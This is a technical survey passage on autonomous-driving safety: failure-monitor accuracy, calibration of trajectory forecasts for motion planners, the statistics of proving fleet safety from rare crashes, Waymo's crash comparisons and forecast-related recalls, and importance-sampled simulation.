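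In *RESCUE* (2026), a detector set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs did so in 26.5%. Each monitor raised its alarm after the last moment for recovery in more than half of the failures where both times could be determined. That moment often came very early, and in some tests a randomly timed alarm would have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures. *RESCUE* also reports that a detector can appear accurate merely because failed runs last longer. In one case, correcting for this lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

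These numbers may not apply to cars. A robot arm can usually stop without creating a new danger, but a car in the oncoming lane cannot, and other drivers react to what it does. Still, the arm results suggest that a developer should recheck a monitor's error rates in each new city and measure how much time its alarms leave for a response.

### When every version is wrong

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals what the policy doesn't know only if the members make different mistakes. If five monitors each missed 10% of failures independently, all five would miss one failure in 100,000, but if they always missed the same failures, they would miss one in ten, the same as a single monitor. Keller and colleagues note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions, so the rate at which all five miss a failure can be much closer to one in ten.

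Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give an example from robot arms. After they moved the objects in one set of tasks, the policy succeeded only 21% of the time. They sampled several actions for each scene and used the variation among them as a warning signal. Its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so the policy was about as consistent when it failed as when it succeeded. Slightly changing the network's weights and comparing the resulting actions raised the AUROC to 0.64. The same method reached 0.96 after a different change in the objects' positions, so a good result on one kind of change is weak evidence that the method will work on another.

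To keep ensemble members different, Li and colleagues train each critic on a different random selection of the data and add a fixed random network to its output. Where there are enough data, training cancels out the random network's contribution, and the critics agree. Where data are scarce, that contribution remains and the critics tend to differ. This helps with the horse-drawn carriage, provided that the policy's inputs distinguish it from an ordinary vehicle.

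Disagreement between the members of an ensemble does not help if the relevant information is missing from the input. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) describes an ensemble that predicts what a car will observe next. If a cyclist is hidden behind a parked van, every member may correctly predict that the van will still be there a moment later, so their disagreement is close to zero even though the cyclist is about to ride out. Gaps in training can have the same effect. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), disagreement about the path rose before one simulated collision, but the ensemble gave no warning in some other dangerous situations, possibly because the training data showed only one side of them.

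Detectors that read a policy's internal state can also miss what the policy misses. REDOUBT, AlpaSafe and the distance score all depend on how the policy represents the scene. If the policy represents the carriage as it would an ordinary van, the distance to the training data will be small and a failure detector may have no signal to detect. A separate check with its own sensors or fixed rules can catch some of these cases. For example, a rule that limits speed next to any space the sensors cannot see into would slow the car beside the parked van even when all five networks predict a clear road.

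## Does better-calibrated uncertainty make driving safer?

Uncertainty estimates make driving safer only if they change what the planner does. Many planners use a forecast's covariance to decide how far to stay from other road users, so a covariance that is too small or too large leads to extra risk or needless delay. Closed-loop tests suggest that greatly overstated uncertainty makes driving worse. There is less evidence that better calibration prevents collisions. In a study that varied both the planner and the predictor, the planner mattered more.

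### From an ellipse to a plan

A *chance constraint* limits the collision probability that a plan may carry. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, built a planner around one. For each mode and time step, it draws an ellipse around another vehicle's predicted position μ that should contain the vehicle's centre with probability p:

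$$(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) \le \beta, \qquad \beta = -2\ln(1-p)$$

Here y is a possible position and Σ is the predicted covariance. For p = 95%, β is 5.99, so the ellipse reaches √5.99 = 2.45 standard deviations from its centre along each axis. The planner enlarges the ellipse by the dimensions of the two vehicles and keeps the ego vehicle's centre outside the enlarged ellipse.

Suppose the oncoming car's position three seconds from now has a true standard deviation of 2 metres along its lane and 0.5 metres across it. Both cars are 4.8 metres long and parallel, as this planner assumes. The last column gives the true chance of a collision at that moment if the ego vehicle is in the same lane, at the edge of the closed stretch.

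| Covariance the planner receives | Half-length of the ellipse | Length of lane closed | Chance that the ellipse contains the car | Collision chance at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true value | 2.4 m | 14.5 m | 53% | 11% |
| Correct | 4.9 m | 19.4 m | 95% | 0.7% |
| Four times the true value | 9.8 m | 29.2 m | 99.999% | 0.00005% |

With the small covariance, the planner accepts an 11% risk while treating it as below 5%. With the large one, it treats nearly 30 metres of lane as off-limits. If the oncoming car travels at 13 metres per second, each point in its lane is off-limits for 2.2 seconds instead of 1.5, which may make the planner miss a usable gap.

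Even with the correct covariance, the risk at the edge is well below the permitted 5%, because a vehicle that leaves the ellipse usually does not cause a crash. Shah and colleagues' region is the smallest that avoids every position in the ellipse. A smaller one could still keep the collision risk below 5%, although they describe theirs as the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability. However, the limit applies separately to each vehicle and time step, so the risk over a whole turn can be higher.

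The constraint also applies to every mode, however unlikely. Mode probabilities affect only how the planner weighs progress and comfort, so correcting the predicted probability of yielding from 90% to 82% would not change which regions are closed.

### When every path looks unsafe

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the *freezing robot problem*, an extreme form of excessive caution in which a planner in a complex enough scene judges every way forward unsafe. One cause is that the uncertainty ellipses around predicted positions grow with time until they cover all the free space. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect forecasts are not enough if the planner treats other people's paths as fixed, because each additional person takes away free space and at some density no path remains.

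The same can happen at the left turn. If oncoming cars arrive every four seconds and the turn needs a five-second gap, a planner that predicts each car's path exactly will wait until the stream ends, unless it accounts for the possibility that a driver will slow down.

People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman therefore forecasts the robot's path and everyone else's together. The model multiplies the separate forecasts by a factor for each pair of people (or person and robot) at each time step:

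$$1-\alpha\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how far apart they try to stay, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place and 0.87 when they are 2h apart. Combinations of paths that nearly collide become improbable, while those in which both sides move over remain likely.

In Trautman's 488 robot runs through a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full cooperative version. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to let it through hit a wall while trying to get out of their way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) notes that people quickly learn to step in front of a robot that always stops, so caution can also lead to more obstruction.

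Mistakes are more dangerous on a street than in a dining hall, because the oncoming driver has priority and is moving much faster. Trautman warns that a robot that expects everyone to give way would be overaggressive and potentially dangerous. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* raises the same concern about planners that forecast how others will respond to each candidate plan, since they assume that everyone else will adapt to the ego vehicle.

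Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, measured how useful such forecasts are by giving one planner three kinds of forecast. The simulated road users reacted to the ego vehicle. The score, out of 100, combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Forecast | Difficult nuPlan scenes | 30 lane-change scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, responds to the ego vehicle's plan | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Learned, ignores the plan | 85.5 | 84.7 |
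| Everyone keeps their current velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Making the forecast respond to the plan helped only in the lane changes. The planner caused no collisions there whichever forecast it used, and the advantage over the learned forecast that ignores the plan came entirely from greater progress. This supports the view that ignoring others' reactions makes a planner too timid, but it doesn't show that modelling those reactions prevents crashes.

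A forecast of how other road users will react is valid only for plans close to the one it assumes. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore penalise the planner for moving away from that plan while it refines its path. Without the penalty, progress in the difficult scenes rose by 4.0 points, but the share of runs with an adequate time to collision fell by 6.3 points.

### A large gain, measured on recordings

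*CCTR* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) reported improvements of 11% to 22% in calibration and 17% to 46% in motion planning. It found that most forecasts from existing predictors were overconfident but about 14% were underconfident, so no single correction factor could suit all of them. The method adds a training penalty when the predicted variance differs from the squared error. A small network then chooses a separate scaling factor for each forecast, using the road user's speed, the surrounding traffic and the map.

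The planning measure was the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took in the recording. With one predictor and a planner that searches random paths, calibration reduced this distance by 46%, from 8.63 with the uncalibrated forecasts to 4.60. That was 17% less than with the best standard calibration method. With a learned planner, the advantage over the best standard method was only 7%.

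The experiment shows that the size of the ellipses can strongly affect a plan. Without calibration, switching to a predictor with less than half the position error reduced the distance from the human driver's path only from 8.63 to 7.90. But the test was open-loop, and a path closer to the human driver's is not necessarily safer.

Another open-loop comparison from the same year, Toyota Research Institute's *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024), found almost no effect. One system produced measurably better predictions than the other, but the two systems' motion plans differed only slightly.

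### Three forecasts in closed loop

Shah and colleagues extended that comparison to closed-loop simulation in February 2026, using nuPlan scenes in which other road users react. Their chance-constrained planner used forecasts from two networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU. The networks share a core, but HAICU also uses the perception system's probabilities for what each object is, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. As a baseline, the researchers assumed that all road users keep their current velocity, with a fixed variance of 0.02 square metres (a standard deviation of 14 centimetres).

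Both networks were trained on a dataset that includes object probabilities, but nuPlan has none, so HAICU was tested without the information it was designed to use. Position error here is the average error of the best of five samples, and the driving scores are shown with standard errors.

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three seconds ahead** | | | |
| Position error (m) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
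| Negative log-likelihood | −1.50 | −1.68 | 40.15 |
| ECE | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Driving score | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| **Eight seconds ahead** | | | |
| Position error (m) | 4.71 | 5.70 | 3.87 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Driving score | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's result to better calibration and conclude that the quality of the predicted distribution matters more to such a planner than position error. At eight seconds, HAICU had the best score despite the largest position error, and its log-likelihood was better than Trajectron++'s. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was no better than Trajectron++'s at eight seconds and slightly worse at three.

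The constant-velocity forecast is further evidence against the calibration explanation. It had by far the lowest ECE at three seconds but not the best driving score. Its log-likelihood was very poor at both horizons, yet its driving score was higher than that of Trajectron++ at both. None of the three forecast measures ranks the forecasts in the same order as the driving score.

This forecast can have a low ECE despite its very poor log-likelihood because ECE averages over confidence levels and can stay low if most road users move steadily, as many in nuPlan do. Log-likelihood heavily penalises errors on the road users that don't. With a variance of 0.02, a single error of 1.35 metres, about this forecast's final error at three seconds, gives a negative log-likelihood of about 43.

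HAICU leads constant velocity by 0.07 in driving score at eight seconds, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.06 if the errors in the two scores are independent. Its lead of 0.24 over Trajectron++ is much clearer, so the main thing to explain is why Trajectron++ scored so badly.

One possible reason is that its ellipses were too large. The reported entropies, 4.61 for Trajectron++ and 2.74 for HAICU, imply that a typical Trajectron++ ellipse had about 6.5 times the area. The ego vehicle also made much less progress with it, covering 43% of the human driver's distance against 68%. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of size directly by multiplying every covariance by a constant:

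| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Score with Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Shrinking the Trajectron++ ellipses to a quarter of their area barely improved its score, so size alone does not explain the gap. Missing modes may explain it better, since rescaling an ellipse cannot add a maneuver that the forecast omits. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with only one scene, in which HAICU forecasts a nearby vehicle's possible right turn and Trajectron++ does not.

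HAICU's best score in the scaling test, 0.77, is only 0.04 above its unscaled score of 0.73, and the standard errors are 0.04 and 0.03. The unscaled version scored 0.79 in the main test, so its two scores differ by more than the supposed gain from scaling. The drop in score with the largest ellipses is more convincing because it appears with both predictors. Shah and colleagues call the Trajectron++ results erratic, but its score falls almost steadily as the ellipses grow. Overstated uncertainty therefore seems to hurt this planner, while the benefit of correcting HAICU's estimates remains unproven.

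### Other closed-loop evidence

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* comes closest to a replication, but it uses a small robot among recorded pedestrians instead of a car. It trains four predictors on each of four datasets, once with ordinary log-likelihood and once with a loss that targets calibration. The calibration loss reduced calibration error in 15 of the 16 pairs. Collisions fell in ten pairs, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Over all runs combined, the collision rate fell from about 16% to 13%.

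The robot's path was longer in 15 of the 16 pairs, so some of the safety gain may come from keeping a greater distance. In the most striking pair, average position error almost tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, while collisions fell from 20% to 9% and the time to reach the goal doubled. A comparison with uncalibrated ellipses enlarged by a constant factor would show whether calibration adds anything beyond caution. The pedestrians also replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the robot by making room for it or blocking it.

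In this planner, more uncertainty can loosen the constraint. The constraint limits the predicted probability density at the robot's position, and a very wide distribution has a low density everywhere. With the published settings and equal uncertainty in all directions, the constraint never requires more than 0.54 metres of separation and disappears once the standard deviation reaches 0.63 metres. A separate rule always requires 0.8 metres. Unless the uncertainty ellipses are elongated, the density constraint therefore has no effect, and calibration must affect this robot through the planner's penalty for being close to a pedestrian relative to the predicted spread.

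*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) varied both the predictor and the planner in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes. One planner used only each road user's most probable path. The other, a *contingency planner*, prepared a separate plan for each of several futures but gave them all the same first moves, so it could commit to one later. Other road users replayed their recorded movements.

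| Forecast | Score, single path | Collisions, single path | Score, contingency | Collisions, contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded future itself | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR (65 million parameters) | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini (9 million) | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Autobot | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Simple motion rules | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

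The contingency planner scored higher with every forecast. Bouzidi and colleagues credit its ability to use several modes, and *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) similarly attributes its planner's safety gain in open-loop tests to planning for several sampled futures. But the contingency planner also did much better with the recorded future, which contains no uncertainty, so some of its advantage must come from other differences between the planners. With 50 scenes, each collision changes the rate by two percentage points, so the smaller differences between predictors mean little.

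The single-path planner did worst with Autobot, whose forecasts changed most from moment to moment. If the most probable mode keeps switching between "yields" and "goes", this planner has to keep changing its plan. Autobot also had the worst log-likelihood, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of unstable forecasts from that of poor likelihood. The simple motion rules gave very steady forecasts and matched the best learned predictor's score with this planner, despite much larger position errors. However, they also led to the most collisions.

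### Which property matters for which planner

| Planner | What it needs most from a forecast | Closed-loop evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the most probable path | The right mode ranked first, and a stable ranking | Bouzidi and colleagues found lower scores with unstable forecasts |
| Chance-constrained | All the relevant modes, with ellipses that have the right coverage at the chosen level | Shah and colleagues found lower scores with enlarged ellipses; the benefit of calibration itself is unclear |
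| Contingency | A set of modes that includes what actually happens | Higher scores with learned forecasts than with simple motion rules |
| Weighs expected costs | Calibrated mode probabilities, especially near the point where the decision changes | None of these tests isolates it |
| Interaction-aware | Correct reactions to the ego vehicle's own plan | Distelzweig and colleagues found more progress in lane changes |

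A low overall ECE is a poor guide for most of these planners. A planner with a 95% chance constraint needs its 95% ellipses to contain 95% of outcomes, and an average over all confidence levels can hide a failure at that level. On one pedestrian dataset in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, ellipses that should have contained 99% of positions contained about 82%. Training for calibration raised coverage only to about 90%, although the average calibration error was already below 0.1.

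Small errors in probability can change the decision of a planner that weighs penalties. With the penalties from the earlier left-turn example, the ego vehicle should go only when the probability of yielding exceeds 99%. A predictor that outputs 99.5% when the true frequency is 97% is off by 2.5 percentage points, but that error makes the ego vehicle turn when it should wait.

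## How much evidence do rare crashes demand, and what do deployed fleets show?

Human drivers cause so few deaths per mile that a fleet can drive very far without causing one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. In the first half of 2026, an estimated 1.02 people died per 100 million miles driven in the US, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Injury crashes are dozens of times more common than fatal ones, and Waymo's fleet already provides strong evidence on injury crashes. However, crash counts are a poor test of the forecasts that guide the driving, and several recalls began with a wrong forecast.

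### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is then e^(−rn), and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$r_{\text{upper}} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A fleet therefore needs about 250 million miles without a death to show a rate below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses factors from 2.99 to 9.21, where 9.21 corresponds to 99.99% confidence.

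The requirement rises as human driving gets safer:

| Human rate, deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 1.19 (2024) | 252 million |
| 1.10 (2025, estimate) | 272 million |
| 1.02 (first half of 2026, estimate) | 294 million |

The first two rates come from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The full-year 2025 rate is probably the better standard for now, because the rate for the first half of that year (1.05) was also lower than the rate for the whole year.

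One death raises the factor from 3.00 to 4.74, and a second raises it to 6.30. At the 2025 human rate, the fleet would need 431 million miles with one death and 572 million with two. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises well-known estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate at such low counts. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that RAND's method gives 243 million miles for one death. The exact upper bound at that distance is 1.95 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09 that RAND used. Human drivers would have at most one death over that distance 26% of the time.

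Showing that a fleet causes 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. The fleet's count has a standard deviation of 6.6, so the gap of 11 is barely large enough for 95% confidence. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances. Fleets have since grown. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, and it added about 92 million there in the next six months. At that pace, 5 billion miles would still take 27 years.

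National death rates are also a questionable benchmark for a city fleet, because they include rural roads and freeways. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted human drivers' crashes on surface streets in the urban areas where Waymo operated. It found 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against this benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

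Waymo had no fatal crashes in the roughly 50 million driverless miles that the study covers, but human drivers would also have none over that distance about one time in three. Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles and says this is still too few to test fatal crashes separately. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, one would expect about six over that distance. Even if Waymo had only two, the difference from the human rate would fall short of 95% confidence.

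### New software and new cities

These calculations assume that every mile tests the same vehicle in the same conditions. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strictest view, that any change to the code invalidates the earlier evidence. On this view, if a new version had driven 20 million miles without a death, those miles would show only that its rate is below 15 deaths per 100 million miles, however far earlier versions had driven.

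Zhao and colleagues look for a middle way that counts earlier evidence without exaggerating it. Suppose an assessor is confident, with probability θ, that the design meets an ambitious goal, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers. If it misses the goal, the method assumes the worst case, a rate just above the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out. After n death-free miles, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below p if

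$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\, e^{(p-\varepsilon)n} \ge 19$$

where ε is the goal. The fraction is the starting odds that the design meets the goal, and each death-free mile raises them. With θ = 0.9, the fleet needs 69 million miles to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million.

The saving depends on a sound argument for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that argument partly on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Engineers can verify much less of a learned predictor this way.

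They use the same approach for a new software version or a new city. After 69 million death-free miles with the old version, the additional death-free miles depend on how sure the assessor is that the change has not made things worse:

| Confidence that the new version or city is no more dangerous | Additional miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessor was 90% sure that the old version met the goal, but for the new one has only a belief about how the two compare.

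A fleet's crash rate can change with the traffic it drives in, even if its software stays the same. If a car has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on quiet streets and 1.5 on busy ones, its overall rate is 0.6 when a tenth of its miles are on busy streets and 1.0 when half are. Expanding from suburbs into a city centre could therefore make the software look worse than before, and expanding from the centre into suburbs could hide the fact that it had become worse.

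### What Waymo's fleet shows

Less severe crashes give useful evidence much sooner. Waymo compares its driverless crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties. It gives more weight to the human data from places where its own cars drive most. Through June 2026, the results were:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
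|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rates as exact. The last row represents only about three crashes, but human drivers would have had 58, and chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large difference. The evidence for some individual cities is much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two on average in the 8.6 million miles there, and would have had none 15% of the time.

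The choice of benchmark can affect the estimated reduction in crashes more than chance does. Many minor injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%, which is outside the interval in the table. Waymo does not apply this correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries.

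Teoh and colleagues read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which include trivial contacts, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human drivers compared | Same counties, weighted towards Waymo's routes | Whole urban areas |
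| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | 0.67 and 3.77 | 0.28 and 1.49 |
| The same in San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 | 0.31 and 1.27 |

Both studies find about 80% fewer injury crashes, but the rates they use for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than a third of that factor. Much of the rest probably comes from whether Waymo is compared with drivers in the dense areas it serves or with drivers across the whole urban area. For police-reportable crashes of any severity, Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction overall (95% interval 60% to 75%), but only 35% in San Francisco.

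The result depends on excluding 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, which were judged too minor to report. Waymo would match the human rate if about 140 of those belonged in the comparison. That seems unlikely, since company reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the crashes excluded across all operators.

Insurance claims data don't depend on crashes being reported to the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*. Waymo took part in that research.

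About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Empty cars cannot account for most of the reduction in crashes themselves. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

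The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below that benchmark does not by itself make a fleet safe.

### Left turns in the crash data

Jang examines what kinds of crashes driverless vehicles have. This doesn't require mileage data, so the analysis can include companies other than Waymo. A language model sorted the crash reports by type. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in a left turn, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers.

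Waymo's crash rates support the same conclusion, whereas a small share alone could mean that other crashes are more frequent. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was 48%.

Jang could not measure how many turning crashes the language model missed. When Jang instead counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn, the ratio was still 0.57 to 0.76 in the simpler comparisons but rose above 1 after an adjustment that made the human crashes more like those of driverless cars. Neither source counts turns, so a fleet could also have few of these crashes because its planned routes avoided difficult left turns.

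A car that overestimates danger may brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found no sign that this happens more often to Waymo's cars than to human drivers. Waymo's cars were struck from behind in two-vehicle crashes 40% less often, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

### Why few crashes do not mean good probabilities

Suppose a predictor gives oncoming drivers a 99.5% chance of yielding in each of 100,000 turns, but only 97% of them yield. The ego vehicle then turns in front of 3,000 drivers who do not yield, instead of the predicted 500. If late braking by either side prevents a collision in all but one of every 3,000 such conflicts, the expected number of crashes is one. If the predictions had been accurate, the expected number would have been 0.17, with about a 15% chance of at least one crash. A developer therefore cannot detect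 the error from the crash count, but could find it within the first thousand turns by logging forecasts and outcomes, because about 30 drivers would fail to yield instead of five.

A predictor can also be wrong in the safe direction. If it gives drivers a 50% chance of yielding when 90% do, the ego vehicle waits too often, and the fleet has a very low crash rate despite the badly calibrated forecasts.

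Outside researchers can study crashes because companies must report them, but the reports do not include the forecasts the system made before each crash. A low crash rate is good evidence that the whole system (sensors, predictor, planner, emergency braking and remote assistance) works well on the roads where it drove, but it provides no separate evidence about the predictor.

### Recalls that began with a wrong forecast

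In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and was angled across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In its February 2024 recall filing, Waymo said both crashes happened because its software incorrectly predicted the pickup's movement, since the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. Waymo had already updated the software by then.

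Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake. The formulas for rare events assume crashes are independent, but a flaw in shared software can cause several crashes in quick succession. If every flaw caused two crashes, ten crashes would represent five independent events, and the relative uncertainty of the count would be about 40% larger than the usual formula gives.

Other companies have recalled software for similar reasons. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's recall filing attributed the crash to an inaccurate prediction of how articulated vehicles move. In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a car that had approached slowly from a driveway and then stopped. Zoox recalled its software because the software had wrongly predicted the car's movement.

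The towed pickup and the bus both involved connected parts that constrain each other's movements, which a predictor may miss if it treats each part as an independent vehicle. The Zoox crash involved an ordinary car whose driver could either pull out or stop. The recall explanations show that the forecasts were wrong, but not what probabilities the predictors had assigned. A predictor might have given the actual movement a 20% chance that the planner ignored, in which case the planner needs to change, or it might have left that movement out altogether, in which case the predictor needs to improve.

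Recalls also cannot provide a failure rate unless the company publishes how often the situation arose. Cruise published this for its June 2022 left-turn crash. It reported one incident in 123,560 turns, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 26,000 turns.

Some failures don't appear in crash statistics. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It isn't publicly known whether the cars failed to detect the closure, misinterpreted it, or detected their own uncertainty but lacked a suitable fallback, so calling the event a failure of uncertainty estimation would be a guess. Waymo's surface-street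 results also don't establish how safe its cars are on freeways.

### Faster evidence from simulation

A simulator can produce miles much faster than a fleet. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings. *TeraSim* puts this at about 2,000 times the human rate, using a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles. That human rate matches the national number of crashes per mile, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo notes that a single vehicle should instead be compared with the number of *crashed vehicles* per mile, which is 3.3 per million. With that rate, the ratio is about 1,300.

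Autoware crashed often enough for ordinary simulation to work, but a planner with 1.86 crashes per million miles would need about 54 million simulated miles to produce the 100 crashes required for a standard error of 10%.

*Importance sampling* reduces this effort by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the probability of scene x in normal traffic, q(x) its probability in the altered simulation, and C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate over N scenes is

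$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose an oncoming driver suddenly speeds up in one of every 100,000 left turns, and the ego vehicle crashes in 20% of those cases. The simulator makes drivers speed up in one of every ten turns, so 10,000 simulated turns produce about 1,000 sudden accelerations and 200 crashes. Each crash is weighted by 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, which gives an estimate of 0.02 crashes per 10,000 turns, or two per million. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million turns to produce 200 crashes.

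The method works badly if the simulator alters too many events at once, because the corrections multiply. If 80 decisions by other road users each contribute a factor of 1.2, a single crash counts as about two million, and the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include it. Developers therefore try to alter only the few decisions that lead to danger. If they overlook a kind of danger, the simulation will still rarely contain it.

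The correction also estimates only the crash rate in simulation. In the example, 200 crashes give a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.3 per million turns. If real drivers speed up three times as often as the model assumes, the true rate is six per million. The ego vehicle's 20% chance of crashing also depends on how the simulated driver reacts. If simulated drivers brake in time in 80% of conflicts but real drivers do so in only 60%, the true rate doubles to 12 per million. More simulation would narrow the interval around two but would not correct these errors in the driver model.

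Simulation can also overstate crash risk. Simulated drivers who never make room for the ego vehicle will cause crashes that real drivers would have prevented, so some of Autoware's crashes may be due to the simulated traffic. One check is to put a model of a human driver in the ego vehicle's place and see whether it crashes about as often as people do. The rates need to match for each type of crash as well as in total, because too many rear-end crashes could offset too few at left turns.

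Another approach starts from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These scenes are realistic at the start, but they include only the kinds of crashes that human drivers have, so a test like this would not have revealed that two robotaxis could hit the same towed pickup.

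Simulation is more reliable for comparing two versions of a policy than for estimating either version's crash rate. If the simulator produces sudden accelerations a third as often as they really occur for both versions, the ratio of their crash rates is still correct as long as these accelerations cause all the crashes. The comparison can still mislead if one version relies more on other drivers to brake. A version that turns into smaller gaps may look equally safe among simulated drivers, who nearly always brake, but crash more often among real drivers, who brake less reliably.

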